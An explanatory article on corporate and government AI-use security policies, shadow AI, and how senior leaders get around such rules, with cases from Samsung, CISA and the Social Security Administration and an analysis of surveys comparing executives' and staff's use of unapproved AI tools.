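# When senior leaders override internal AI security rules, and what follows

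## What an internal AI security policy is and who enforces it

An internal AI security policy is an organization's own rules on which AI systems its people may use or release, with what data, and after which approvals. Companies began writing such rules in earnest in 2023, in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT and office workers started pasting their work into it. Because the rules are private, the organization decides who checks that people follow them and what happens to those who don't. The weakness of this arrangement is that the rules also bind the executives who approve them and pay the staff who enforce them.

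The core of a typical policy is a list of approved tools and the data each may receive. GitLab, which makes software for programmers, has such a list for its customer support staff, *AI tool selection*, in its public handbook. GitLab sorts its data by color. Red data, such as customer records and passwords, may go only into GitLab's own assistant, Duo, and a few in-house tools. Staff may also use Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and several other outside products, but only after removing any Red data. Some tools are approved for narrower uses. Recruiters may use Metaview to transcribe an interview if the candidate consents, and sales staff may use Gong to record customer calls, but never personnel or legal meetings. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot are banned, with a small exception for studying competitors.

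Other companies also restrict which accounts staff may use. Voyager Technologies' *AI Tools Usage Policy* bars staff from doing company work through a personal AI account, which no contract between the company and the vendor would cover. Policies also call for review before deployment, a check of an AI system before the company uses it or releases it to customers. GitLab's corporate AI security team reviews new AI features before release, as well as requests to bring in outside tools.

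### Samsung's ban of 2023

A leak at Samsung Electronics is the usual example of why companies want such rules. Kim (2023) reported in *Spooked by data leak, Samsung bans use of ChatGPT, other AI tools* that in early 2023 a Samsung engineer uploaded internal source code to ChatGPT to check it for errors. Jo (2023), in *Samsung bans AI chatbots after leak*, counted three cases of engineers uploading sensitive information, all in the chipmaking division.

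On April 28 Samsung sent a memo to its phone and appliance division barring staff, including executives, from using ChatGPT and similar chatbots at work. The chip division kept some access under tighter limits. Samsung reasoned that text sent to a chatbot is stored on someone else's servers, where the company would struggle to retrieve or delete it, and that it might reach other users (Carrier Management, 2023, reprinting Bloomberg's report on the memo). Staff who broke the rule risked dismissal. Samsung also asked them to keep company information out of chatbots on their own devices, where it had no means of checking.

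Samsung called the restriction temporary, and it ended about three years later. In April and May 2026, the company tested Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude with 2,500 employees and decided to give access only to those who had completed security training, according to Digital Today. The phone and appliance division opened all three services to staff on June 12. By June 22, the business version of ChatGPT had reached Samsung's whole South Korean workforce (PYMNTS, *Samsung Rolls Out OpenAI Tools to Workforce in Major Enterprise Push*, 2026). The reversal followed a call from the executive chairman, Lee Jae-yong, for faster adoption of outside AI (Nam, *Samsung Electronics to introduce ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude in operations*, 2026). It was not irregular, since Samsung ran a trial and attached conditions, but outsiders can't tell how much the change owed to better security and how much to the chairman's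 wishes.

### From a request to an alert

Suppose a marketing analyst wants an AI service that summarizes recorded interviews. She fills in a request form. Someone in security finds out where the recordings would go, how long the vendor keeps them, whether the vendor trains its models on them, and what else the tool could reach, such as her mail or calendar. A lawyer reads the contract. In some companies the decision then goes to a committee drawn from several departments, as KPMG's *Shadow AI is already here* (2025) recommends. At GitLab, IT, legal, privacy and security staff tend to refuse a new tool if the company already pays for one that does much the same.

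The analyst may get a yes, a no, or an exception, which is formal permission for a named person or case to depart from a rule. Under GitLab's handbook, for example, support staff may copy customer data classified as Red onto their laptops while a customer's case is open, if they log their actions in the case record and delete the copy when the case closes. Other exceptions to GitLab's acceptable use policy need approval from the security, legal and personnel departments.

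All this handles the people who ask. For those who don't, companies rely on software, and there are two main kinds.

When someone opens a website on a company laptop, a blocking filter on the laptop or the company network checks the site's address against a list. If the address is on the list, the page doesn't load, or a warning appears instead.

Data-loss software inspects the content of text and files leaving the company, for instance when someone pastes a paragraph into a web form or attaches a spreadsheet. It checks for patterns that suggest sensitive data, such as a string of digits in the format of a card number, a "confidential" label, or a fragment of known source code. When it finds a match, it can stop the transfer, ask the user to confirm, or allow the transfer and alert the security team.

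Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026), in *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, interviewed 32 people, most of them senior, at 27 Australian operators of water, energy and communications networks about how they use such controls. All 27 organizations blocked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, on government advice, but only a few blocked every unapproved tool. More preferred to monitor what staff did and then talk to them about it. Several interviewees thought a strict ban would push people onto their own phones, where the company can't monitor them, and one pointed out that anybody can photograph a screen. At one operator, the data-loss software logged more than 1,300 events in a month, each of which goes no further than the log unless someone in security decides to ask the person concerned about it.

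The software also misses some AI use. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) explains why AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out on the user's computer, are harder to spot than chatbots. A chatbot runs in a browser, on a site with a recognizable address. An agent may connect through a relay with an innocuous name, and network monitoring won't reveal which program on the computer opened the connection. A model that runs entirely on the computer produces no outside traffic. The paper's detector runs on the computer itself, and in a small test on one machine it caught an intermittently running agent in about one scan out of three. The Australian interviewees who reported no unapproved agents may have been right, but ordinary network monitoring would be a poor way to check.

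### What counts as shadow AI

Shadow AI is the use of AI tools for work that the organization has not approved. The name comes from shadow IT, an older term for hardware or software that staff use without the IT department's approval, such as a private file-sharing account. Shadow AI is a form of shadow IT, but it has some features of its own. A chatbot needs no installation, and it is useful only if staff give it the text of their work. Agents can write scripts and install further tools, which nobody has approved either. AI can also be added to software that the company approved years ago. Some of the Australian interviewees complained that vendors had switched on AI features before anyone could assess them.

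Careless use of an approved tool isn't shadow AI. A GitLab employee who pastes a customer's password into Claude breaks the policy, but Claude is on the approved list. The Samsung leak probably falls in the same category. Kim reported that Samsung had until then allowed its engineers to use ChatGPT to fix problems in source code, though Canale and Soulis cite the leak as an example of the risks of shadow AI. The boundary isn't always clear. One Australian interviewee described staff using approved technology, and data they were allowed to see, in ways that nobody had assessed.

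Some organizations have no AI policy. Someone who uses ChatGPT there may expose just as much data as someone breaking a policy elsewhere, but has broken no rule. Whether a tool counts as shadow AI therefore depends on the employer. GitLab forbids ChatGPT for ordinary work, while Samsung now provides it to employees.

The broadest figures on this come from a survey by the University of Melbourne and the accounting and consulting firm KPMG, which helped to fund it. The university team carried out the research independently. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports answers from 48,340 people in 47 countries, collected between November 2024 and January 2025. Of the employees who used AI at work, 70% used free public tools and 42% used tools that their employer provided (people could choose both). Some 44% admitted to using AI in ways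 that broke their employer's policies, 13% rarely and 31% sometimes or more often. Almost half (48%) had put company information, such as sales or customer data, into a public AI tool.

None of these figures is an exact count of shadow AI. The 70% includes people whose employers allow the public tools, and the 44% includes people who misused approved ones. The 44% is still the closest figure available, and it may be too low, since people tend to understate their own misconduct even in an anonymous survey. And 56% had used an AI tool at work without knowing whether they were allowed to.

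Gillespie and colleagues also compared employees by the kind of policy they worked under. The right-hand column below covers conduct such as uploading company information or copyrighted material to public AI tools.

| Employer's position on generative AI | Employees reporting it | AI users who admit such conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Bans it | 6% | 67% |
| Has a policy guiding its use | 34% | 56% |
| Employee doesn't know | 19% | 38% |
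| No policy | 41% | 33% |

The researchers take this as a sign that bans may not work, but the data are weak evidence for that. The questions about misuse concern employees who use AI, so the 67% largely leaves out people who obeyed a ban by not using AI. Some employers will also have imposed a ban because their staff were already uploading things, as Samsung did. The table supports a weaker claim, that many people carry on despite a written rule.

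The survey is nearly two years old, but the Australian interviews, which ran from December 2025 to April 2026, suggest that the practice has continued. Only one of the 27 organizations reported no shadow AI, which it credited to early and thorough blocking. At other organizations, some interviewees guessed that 80 or 90% of staff used it.

The extent of the harm is less certain. The Australians described mostly minor incidents, though one organization had a privacy breach when somebody shared code containing personal information. Canale and Soulis cite a 2025 IBM study in which companies with a lot of shadow AI paid on average $670,000 more per data breach. Those companies may well have been laxer about security in other ways too.

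### Who reports to whom

The chief information security officer, or CISO, is the executive responsible for an organization's information security. The chart below shows an invented company with a simple structure. Real reporting lines vary, and some CISOs report directly to the chief executive.

```
                  Board of directors
                          |
                   Chief executive
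                          |
       +------------------+------------------+
       |                  |                  |
 Finance chief     Technology chief    Marketing chief
                          |                  |
                        CISO          Marketing staff
                          |
                    Security team
```

The written rules apply to staff of every rank. GitLab's acceptable use policy covers all staff, and Samsung's ban covered executives. But enforcement depends heavily on the offender's seniority. If a marketing analyst uploads a customer list to a chatbot, someone on the security team writes to her, perhaps copying her manager, and she stops. If the finance chief pastes unpublished quarterly results into a personal chatbot account, the software raises the same alert, but it goes to a junior employee whose department depends on the finance chief for its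 budget. If the offender is the technology chief, the CISO has to confront the person who decides her pay and promotion.

A power asymmetry exists when the person bound by a rule controls the career or budget of the person enforcing it. This allows overrides. An override is any act by which a person in authority stops a rule from having its effect, whether by breaking it, obtaining an exception, signing off on the risk, pressuring the enforcers or rewriting the rule. GitLab divides the power to approve exceptions among several departments, so a senior person can't get one by persuading a single official. This is less effective against a chief executive, because all of those departments ultimately answer to that person.

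Frontier AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, need rules on what their staff may do with AI tools, as other employers do. They also have safety frameworks, which govern the models themselves. In its framework, a lab publishes which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards each level of capability requires. The framework can affect whether a model may go on sale. The employees who run the tests likewise rank below the executives who decide on the release.

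## Five ways a leader can get past a rule

Suppose the finance chief of the invented company wants a chatbot to summarize the quarterly results before they are public, which the AI policy forbids. She has five ways around the policy, which differ in the records they leave and in who gets a chance to stop her.

A leader can violate the rule, which means breaking it while it still applies to her. If she pastes company figures into an outside AI tool, data-loss software may log it on a company laptop, but there will probably be no record on her own phone. The security team can object only once it finds out, and by then the figures are on someone else's server. Most of the harm falls on the company and any investors who lose money if the figures leak.

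A leader can ask for an exception, which leaves the rule in place for everyone else. The request and approval are normally kept on file, and the approver can refuse before the leader acts. A careful approver also records which tool and data the exception covers and when it ends. Without those details, people may disagree later about what the leader was allowed to do.

Risk acceptance is a signed decision by an authorized official to proceed despite a known risk that the company hasn't fixed. It's easy to confuse with an exception, which is a decision about whether a rule applies to someone, such as the finance chief. Typically, staff describe the danger, estimate how likely and how serious it is, and suggest ways to reduce it. A senior official then signs or refuses. This leaves the fullest record of the five methods, because the warning and the decision to go ahead are in the same file.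 The staff who wrote the warning can object, but the official may be entitled to overrule them. The harm often falls on customers or members of the public who never see the form.

She could also phone the CISO, say that she needs a yes by Friday, and mention that she is about to settle next year's budgets. This is pressure, which means getting the staff who enforce a rule to approve, delay or stay silent against their own judgment. Afterward the file contains an ordinary approval, or nothing. The CISO is best placed to object, but she controls his budget. If he gives in and the figures leak, the record will show that he approved the request.

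Finally, a leader can get a rule change, which rewrites the rule to allow what it used to forbid. Samsung did this openly in 2026, and frontier AI labs can do it with their safety frameworks. The new text records the change, but the reasons for it may go unrecorded. If a committee or board has to approve the change, it can object beforehand. Afterward, there is no breach to report, and everyone else in the company may do the same thing.

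| Route | Record it leaves | Who can object | Who bears the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | Software logs, if any | Security staff, once they find out | The organization and the people whose data leaks |
| Exception | Request and approval, ideally with limits | The staff who grant it, beforehand | The organization and the people whose data it covers |
| Risk acceptance | Signed form that names the risk | The staff who assess the risk, though the signer can overrule them | Often outsiders who had no say |
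| Pressure | An ordinary approval, or nothing | The employee under pressure, at some risk to their career | The same people as above, plus the employee who takes the blame |
| Rule change | New text, perhaps without reasons | Whoever must approve the policy | Everyone the old rule protected |

Of the five routes, only a violation breaks a rule. If the finance chief uses an exception, a risk acceptance or a rule change, she can truthfully say that she followed the policy, and the same is often true if she uses pressure. A company that counts only breaches will therefore miss most of the times a leader gets past a rule. Leaders can also combine routes, for example by pressuring a subordinate to grant an exception and then exceeding its terms.

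### The ChatGPT exception at CISA

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), defends US government networks and critical infrastructure against cyberattacks. When Madhu Gottumukkala became its acting director in May 2025, DHS blocked ChatGPT for most employees, because whatever they typed into the public version would go to OpenAI. They could instead use DHSChat, an in-house chatbot that keeps their text inside federal networks.

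On January 27, 2026, Politico reported that Gottumukkala had uploaded government contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT the previous summer. TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT* (2026) summarizes the account of Politico's sources, four unnamed DHS officials. Three of them said that he had personally asked for access soon after he arrived. Lacsina's *Indian-origin US cyber agency chief uploaded sensitive files to ChatGPT* reports that CISA's Office of the Chief Information Officer granted him a temporary exception as part of an effort to explore AI tools. The documents weren't classified, but they were marked "for official use only", a label the government puts on sensitive information that it doesn't want to make public.

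Security sensors detected the uploads in August and raised several automatic alerts in the first week alone, one official said. Senior DHS officials then began reviewing whether the uploads had harmed government security or broken department policy. The department's acting general counsel and chief information officer helped assess the damage. Gottumukkala went through the uploads with senior DHS officials and met CISA's chief information officer and chief counsel to discuss how to handle such material. After such an exposure, DHS policy calls for an investigation and a decision on discipline, which can range from retraining to the loss of a security clearance. DHS had not published the review's conclusions when the story broke.

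CISA disputes part of this account. Its director of public affairs, Marci McCarthy, said Gottumukkala had permission to use ChatGPT "with DHS controls in place" and that the use was "short-term and limited". She said he last used it in mid-July, under a temporary exception that some other employees also had. Hansen, a reporter for the trade publication MeriTalk, pointed out that this doesn't fit the timeline from Politico's sources, who put the alerts in August. Automatic alerts normally go off when a file is uploaded, so a delay of several weeks would need explaining. In her quoted remarks, McCarthy did not deny that he uploaded the documents.

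The dates matter because the exception was temporary. If it had ended by August, any use of ChatGPT that month was a violation, whatever the documents contained, and somebody had also failed to restore the block. If it was still in effect, whether the use was a violation depends on what the exception allowed.

Permission to use a tool doesn't necessarily cover every document a person might put into it. GitLab's staff, for example, may use Claude but may not give it customer records. McCarthy's mention of controls suggests that Gottumukkala's permission also had limits. The alerts don't prove that he exceeded them, because the software reacts to a file's content and can't determine what someone's exception allows. But unless his allowed documents "for official use only", he received an exception and then broke its terms. This wasn't shadow AI in the strict sense, because he had approval for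 the tool.

Gottumukkala may also have applied pressure. One official told Politico that he had "forced CISA's hand" to get ChatGPT and had then abused it. That claim comes from a single anonymous source, and CISA describes an ordinary exception. But the office that decided on his request was part of the agency he was running, so its staff had reason to find a refusal awkward even if he never pressed them.

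On February 5, Charles Grassley, the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, requested records, including those that could settle the matter. In a letter with eight questions, Grassley (2026) asked Gottumukkala why he had sought access, what the "short-term and limited" scope was meant to be and turned out to be, and whether anyone had given him guidance. He requested copies of every uploaded document and an unredacted copy of the review, and asked whether anyone had tried to get OpenAI to remove the files. The deadline for a reply was February 19.

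A week after that deadline, DHS moved Gottumukkala to its headquarters. Nick Andersen, CISA's top cybersecurity official, took over as acting director, according to Axios' *CISA acting director shifted to new role at DHS* (2026). Cybersecurity Dive called the move a removal. A senior DHS official quoted by MeriTalk praised Gottumukkala's "remarkable job in a thankless task" and said his new title was director of strategic implementation.

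This doesn't look like a penalty for the uploads. Gottumukkala was already facing criticism over a polygraph exam that DHS said he had failed, which he disputed. He had also tried to remove CISA's chief information officer, one of the people who had discussed the uploads with him, but other political appointees blocked the attempt. TechRepublic gives no motive for the attempt, but it clearly shows the imbalance of power between the two officials.

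### The Social Security records (not an AI case)

The CISA case involves no published risk acceptance, but there is a well-documented one, unrelated to AI, from the Social Security Administration. It concerns Numident, the agency's master file of Social Security card applications, which holds names, birth dates, parents' names and Social Security numbers.

In August 2025 Charles Borges, the agency's chief data officer, alleged that colleagues had copied the file to a cloud system without independent security controls. They came from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting operation that Elon Musk first led. Borges's lawyers sent his account to Congress and to the Office of Special Counsel, a federal agency that handles whistleblower complaints. Government Accountability Project's *Protected Whistleblower Disclosure of Charles Borges* (2025) describes the decision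 almost day by day.

A court order had restricted the DOGE team's access to personal data since March. On June 6 the Supreme Court lifted the restriction while the case continued. Four days later John Solly, who worked with the team, asked for a cloud environment that could hold Numident data, and by June 11 the team also wanted full administrative control of it.

On June 12 a career official sent a "Risk Acceptance Request Form" to Aram Moghaddassi, a former engineer at Musk's companies who became the agency's chief information officer that month. The form rated the risk as very high, for four reasons:

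- The project had no authority to operate, the formal clearance for a government system to run and handle sensitive data.
- The developers planned to bring in Numident and could bring in other live records too. Unauthorized access to Numident would have a "catastrophic impact".
- The developers would control the system in place of the agency's infrastructure division, so they could open parts of it to the public.
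- They could also install services that the government had not approved.

The assessors recommended working with the infrastructure division, obtaining the clearance and not using live data. Agency policy required the chief information officer to sign for a risk that high.

On June 23 staff approved administrative control but held back the data until they understood how to monitor it. Borges later heard that the information security office had ruled out moving live data to a test system. On June 25 officials took the question to Michael Russo, a former chief information officer who had become an adviser in March. They told him that the copy would contain live data, and his answer began "Approved".

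On July 15 Moghaddassi signed a provisional authority to operate. "I have determined the business need is higher than the security risk," he wrote, and he accepted all the risks. NPR's reporter saw both the risk assessment and the signed acceptance, so the evidence doesn't rest on Borges alone, according to the NPR report carried by Michigan Public, *Whistleblower says Trump officials copied millions of Social Security numbers* (2025). NPR also found that the data had apparently been moved in late June, two or three weeks before Moghaddassi accepted the risk.

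The agency denies that the data were unsafe. Its commissioner, Bisignano (2025), told the chairman of the Senate Finance Committee in September that the acting chief information security officer had looked into the allegation and found it "unfounded". He wrote that the data were on a secured and constantly monitored server that had historically held them. He also said that the agency had followed its standard process, that it had never moved Numident to a private cloud, and that nobody had gained unauthorized access. According to him, Borges hadn't raised his concerns with his peers in security before August 6.

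Part of this dispute may be about wording, since the request was for a "virtual private cloud", a separate section of the agency's existing Amazon cloud, and Bisignano answered that the agency has no private cloud there. Other differences are harder to explain this way. The agency told NPR that senior career officials had administrative access and that its security team oversaw the system. But on August 11 an agency employee told Borges that two cloud accounts belonging to Moghaddassi had been created according to policy, but that their own users administered them and the infrastructure division did not manage them. Bisignano's letter doesn't mention Russo's approval or Moghaddassi's acceptance.

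Later disclosures weakened the agency's assurances without confirming the June copy. In January 2026 the Justice Department corrected earlier statements to the court, in a notice that the plaintiffs' lawyer, Swift (2026), forwarded to the appeals court. The department disclosed that for ten days in March 2025, DOGE staff had shared data through Cloudflare, an outside server that the agency had not approved for its data. The agency hadn't known and could not determine exactly what they had shared. The notice mostly describes other conduct, three months before the alleged copying, so American Oversight's *What Did DOGE Do With Your Data?* goes too far in saying that it "seemingly confirmed" Borges's allegations. American Oversight, a watchdog group, sued for related records in November 2026. In July, Senators Whitehouse and Wyden (2026) were still asking whether the agency had carried out a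 full forensic audit.

There is no public proof that anyone outside the agency obtained data from the copy. A separate complaint in 2026 alleged that a former DOGE engineer had taken Social Security data to use in a new job. He denies wrongdoing, TechSpot reported.

If the copy leaked, the people in the file would suffer most, through identity theft or the loss of benefits, and the government might have to issue new Social Security numbers to everyone. Moghaddassi had written that he accepted the risks, and Borges's lawyers replied that "it is the American people who assume the risk". Democratic staff of the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs reported that an internal assessment put the likelihood of a breach with a "catastrophic adverse effect" at between 35 and 65%. A range that wide looks more like a category on a scoring form than a calculated forecast, but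 the assessors clearly didn't consider the danger remote.

### When an override is legitimate

Leaders are entitled to weigh risk against benefit. Security staff are good at finding dangers, but they may know little about what the organization loses by saying no, and they are more likely to be blamed for a leak than for a missed opportunity. Sometimes the right decision is to go ahead against security staff's advice.

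Such a decision is legitimate if it meets four conditions:

- **Authority.** The leader has the power to make this particular decision, and high rank alone doesn't confer it.
- **Knowledge of the risk.** Someone competent has explained the danger, or the leader already understands it.
- **A record.** Somebody writes down who decided what, and why, at the time or very soon afterward.
- **Answerability.** Someone outside the leader's control can examine the decision and reverse it or penalize the leader.

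These conditions test how a leader decides, so a decision can meet all of them and still be foolish or illegal. An exception, a risk acceptance or a rule change can meet them. Pressure on the CISO fails because the record then attributes the finance chief's decision to the CISO, and a secret violation fails because nobody can examine it.

The exception at CISA may well have been legitimate. The chief information officer's office apparently had the power to grant it, the department knew why it blocked ChatGPT, and CISA says controls were in place. The worry is that the request came from the head of the office's own agency.

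The uploads are harder to defend. CISA has not publicly cited any decision to allow these particular documents to go to OpenAI. If there was none, nobody with the authority to weigh that risk did so, and the main record is a set of automatic alerts. Answerability worked better, at least at first. DHS oversees CISA, so DHS officials could question the acting director more freely than his own staff could. But outsiders can't tell whether the review had any consequences without seeing its findings.

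The Social Security case looks stronger on paper. Policy assigned the decision to the chief information officer, so Moghaddassi had the authority to accept the risk. But no official can waive a legal duty, and Borges alleges that the project broke several federal laws. Russo's authority is less clear, since he no longer held that post. Staff had warned both men that the project involved live data. A written record exists, but Moghaddassi apparently signed it late, and it doesn't explain the "business need". According to a news report included in a hearing record (U.S. Congress, 2026), the documents in the complaint don't reveal why DOGE wanted the project. Borges said he was later told that it was meant to improve data exchange with other parts of government.

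Answerability is the weakest part. Moghaddassi accepted the risk of a system that ran under his own accounts. Borges says that the DOGE staff he questioned never replied and that the agency's lawyers advised employees not to answer him. The agency did review his complaint, but the reviewers were judging a decision made by their own organization. The office of the chief information security officer is part of the chief information officer's organization, and Bisignano also lists the agency's chief information officers among those who took part in the review.

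Also requiring agreement from everyone who would suffer the harm would rule out too much, since no agency can consult 300 million people before it moves a database. But somebody the leader doesn't control, such as a court, a regulator or a legislature, can act for them. Answerability matters more than paperwork because a leader can order and sign a form in an afternoon but can't be his own independent superior.

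Paperwork is even harder in an emergency. Suppose malware is spreading toward a water company's pump controls at three in the morning. The approved AI tool is down, and the engineer on call wants to give the malware and some network logs to an outside AI service that the company bans. The emergency plan allows the operations chief to suspend security rules for 24 hours. The engineer warns her that the logs show the layout of the control network and would help an attacker if they leaked. She decides that losing the pumps would be worse. She permits only that service, for that night only, tells him to remove customer records first, and dictates a two-line note for the incident log. At nine that morning she explains her decision to the board's risk committee, which can end the arrangement and discipline her.

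That override meets all four conditions, even though she never filled in a form. If the engineer had been too busy to write the note until morning, the override would still have been legitimate, because the committee could have examined the decision within hours. The released Social Security documents describe no comparable emergency, and the formal acceptance in that case came weeks later.

Small changes to the facts would alter the verdict. If the engineer kept using the service for a month, the operations chief's authority would cover only the first day. If she told him to leave his use of the service out of the log, the committee would have nothing to examine. If the plan gave her no power to suspend the rules, she might still be right to save the pumps, but it would be a violation, and she would be asking the board to forgive it.

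## Do senior leaders use unapproved AI more than their staff?

Senior leaders probably do use unapproved AI more than their staff, though the gap is smaller than headlines suggest. Since mid-2025, several companies have surveyed employees about unapproved AI use and broken down some of the answers by rank, and senior people usually admit to more of it. These surveys count only violations, so they miss leaders who got an exception or had the rule rewritten.

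### What people told the pollsters

The largest sample of senior people comes from TrustedTech, a California company that sells Microsoft's cloud services and AI tools. Its polling firm, Censuswide, surveyed 2,001 employees between March 19 and 24, 2026, half in the UK and half in the US. According to TrustedTech's *Bosses Using Banned AI Are the Biggest Threat to Workplace Data Security*, 65% of "decision-makers" used AI tools that their employer hadn't approved, against 31% of employees below that level. Among the C-suite (the chief executive, finance chief and their peers), 73% did. Results were similar in the two countries. Lagonsin (2026), in *UK senior leaders more likely to use Shadow AI tools*, reports 62% of decision-makers against 31% of other employees in the UK, and Channel Insider's *TrustedTech* (2026) reports 67% of decision-makers in the US.

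TrustedTech's figures don't quite support its claim that unapproved use rises "almost perfectly with seniority". Among entry-level employees, 36% reported unapproved use, compared with 31% of everyone below decision-maker level. If the 31% includes entry-level employees, the more senior staff in that group must have reported a lower rate than the entry-level employees.

The company's headline figure of 48% for all employees also needs care. It is exactly halfway between the 65% for decision-makers and the 31% for other employees, which implies that decision-makers made up about half the sample, a higher share than in most workplaces. If 15% of employees were decision-makers, the same rates would give an overall figure of about 36%. Such a large group of decision-makers must also include many middle managers, who have little power over company policy.

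The most dramatic figure comes from a survey by Cybernews, a technology news site, in which 93% of executives and senior managers used unapproved AI tools, compared with 73% of managers and 62% of professionals, according to TechRadar's *Many workers are using unapproved AI tools at work*. Cybernews polled 1,003 US employees online through the survey company Cint from August 13 to 22, 2025, according to EMARKETER's *Employee data most at risk from unapproved AI use*. The figure for the whole sample was 59%, lower than for any of those three groups, so there must have been other workers who used such tools less. The gap between the most senior and most junior employees may therefore be wider than the 31 points between executives and professionals.

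UpGuard, which sells software for managing cyber risk, ran two surveys in the summer of 2025. One covered 1,020 employees in the US and UK, recruited through the online platform Prolific between July 30 and August 11. The other covered 542 security leaders in the US, Canada, India and the Asia-Pacific region, recruited by the survey company Dynata between August 18 and 31. UpGuard's announcement (2025) described senior leaders as "50% more likely to use shadow AI", but Wright (2025), in *Shadow AI*, specifies that the 50% refers to regular use. CIO Dive reports that overall use was highest among mid-level managers and low-level employees, so executives were more likely to use unapproved tools regularly but no more likely to have used them at all.

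About 90% of the security leaders in UpGuard's other survey also used unapproved tools. But they came from a different panel than the 1,020 employees, and mostly from different countries, so we can't learn much about how use varies with rank by comparing the two groups.

Nitro's *Enterprise AI* (2026), published in April, reports a smaller gap, with 68% of executives and 50% of employees having used unapproved tools. (Nitro gives the period for executives as three months in one place and six in another.) Nitro, which sells document software with AI features, worked with the polling firms Zogby Analytics and Pollfish to survey over 1,000 professionals in the US, UK and Canada, 103 of them C-suite executives. The detailed answers show the opposite pattern from UpGuard's, with employees slightly more likely than executives to have used unapproved tools more than ten times (16% to 12%). With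 so few executives, that difference could easily be chance.

The newest of these surveys shows the steepest rise with seniority. In May 2026 Neon Cyber, a browser security company, surveyed 227 American knowledge workers, all of whom used AI at work. Yang (2026), in *Shadow AI Risk Doesn't Shrink With Seniority. It Grows*, reports unapproved use by 14% of individual contributors (employees who manage nobody), 63.7% of team leads, managers and directors, and 70% of vice presidents and above. Nearly all of the rise comes between the first two groups, so the pattern looks more like a single step than the "close to linear" one Yang describes.

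| Survey | Senior group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| TrustedTech, March 2026 | 65% of decision-makers | 31% of employees below them |
| Cybernews, August 2025 | 93% of executives and senior managers | 62% of professionals |
| UpGuard, July–August 2025 | Executives highest in regular use | Mid-level managers and low-level staff highest in overall use |
| Nitro, published April 2026 | 68% of C-suite executives | 50% of employees |
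| Neon Cyber, May 2026 | 70% of vice presidents and above | 14% of individual contributors |

The figures for staff range from 14% to 62%, far more widely than those for leaders. Differences in survey wording and recruitment strongly affect the results, so averaging the rows would be a mistake.

### Surveys of attitudes

Other surveys asked what people think or would be willing to do. In November 2025 Sapio Research surveyed 2,000 employees for BlackFog, a company that sells software to stop data leaks. Half were in the UK and half in the US, and all worked at organizations with more than 500 employees. BlackFog (2026) reports that 69% of presidents and C-level executives believed speed matters more than privacy or security, as did 66% of directors and senior vice presidents. Only 38% of junior executives and 37% of administrative staff agreed.

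This is good evidence that leaders and staff differ in attitude, but it doesn't show who breaks the rules. A chief executive who thinks speed matters more can still use the approved chatbot, and a clerk who disagrees may paste a customer list into ChatGPT to meet a deadline. BlackFog also asked about conduct and found that 49% of respondents used unapproved tools, but its announcement gives that figure only for the whole sample.

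An earlier poll is less useful here than its publicity implied. In June 2025 Censuswide surveyed 1,002 US office workers for CalypsoAI, an AI security company. SecurityInfoWatch's *Even Security Leaders Are Breaking AI Rules* reports that 52% would break their employer's AI policy if it made their job easier. Security professionals were less willing, at 42%. In the C-suite, 28% had given proprietary company information to an AI system, though that may not have broken the rules. The C-suite also had the highest share of people who didn't know what an AI agent was, at 38%, which is a reason to doubt their judgment of the risks but doesn't measure disobedience.

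*AI Agents at Work 2026*, a report from Okta, which sells software for managing logins and access, gives a figure for unapproved AI use among workers but not among executives. The research firm Apprize360 surveyed 292 executives and 492 knowledge workers for the report in March 2026. Among the workers, 52% admitted to using AI tools without approval. Among the executives, 90% were confident that they could see which tools were in use, and 95% were confident that their employees used AI responsibly.

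### One survey published twice

In June 2026 Teramind, which sells employee-monitoring software, announced that 69% of C-suite leaders put speed over security when using AI tools, compared with 37% of frontline employees. The figures seemed to support BlackFog's finding independently. Teramind's *Your Approved AI Tools Are the New Governance Blind Spot* (2026) attributes the underlying report to 300 C-level security executives, plus outside data from IBM and the research firm Gartner. That can't be the source of the comparison, because security executives can't answer for frontline employees, or for the finance and marketing chiefs who make up much of a C-suite.

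Three figures in Teramind's *The Shadow AI Behavior Report* (2026) almost certainly come from BlackFog: 69% for "C-Suite / President", 66% for directors and senior vice presidents, and 37% for administrative staff. BlackFog had published the same percentages for the same grades five months earlier. Teramind gives no source for them, and adds a figure for managers, "~50% (est.)", without explaining the estimate. The report repeats six more of BlackFog's results elsewhere, including the 33% of people who had shared research or data sets and the 21% who expected their employer to look the other way. It states in a methodology note that it "synthesizes" research by others.

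Human Resources Director's *Shadow AI governance gap is widest among senior leaders, report finds* (2026) presented the figures Teramind had copied from BlackFog, then cited BlackFog as a "separate" survey with a similar pattern. It also misreported BlackFog's question, saying that 69% of top executives were comfortable with unapproved AI use among their staff. In July, Yang quoted an Australian news segment in which "close to 70%" of C-suite leaders preferred speed to security, and took it as support for Neon Cyber's own 70%. The segment's figure probably also came from BlackFog. Even if it didn't, it measured an opinion, while Neon Cyber had counted people who used unapproved tools.

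Cybernews's figure has been reused in the same way. Teramind's promotional web page for *Shadow AI Has Become a Behavioral Data-Movement Risk* lists the 93% figure for executives under the heading "What our research uncovered". The introduction mentions outside research, but nothing on the page attributes this figure to Cybernews. Several articles may rest on one poll, so anyone collecting evidence on executives and AI should trace each percentage to its original respondents.

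### Who answered, and what "unapproved" meant to them

Nearly all the sponsors sell something that would help with the problem they describe. TrustedTech reports that 47% of decision-makers would probably turn to personal AI tools if their employer cut access to save money, then pitches its service for preparing companies for Microsoft's Copilot. BlackFog had just launched a product to detect shadow AI (BlackFog's *Shadow AI Threat Grows Inside Enterprises*). Cybernews is a publisher, but nexos.ai, which sells an AI platform to businesses, used the survey in its publicity (Pressat's *The AI approval paradox*). These commercial interests give the sponsors a reason to choose questions that produce alarming results and to put the most alarming one in the headline, though they don't show that anyone invented answers.

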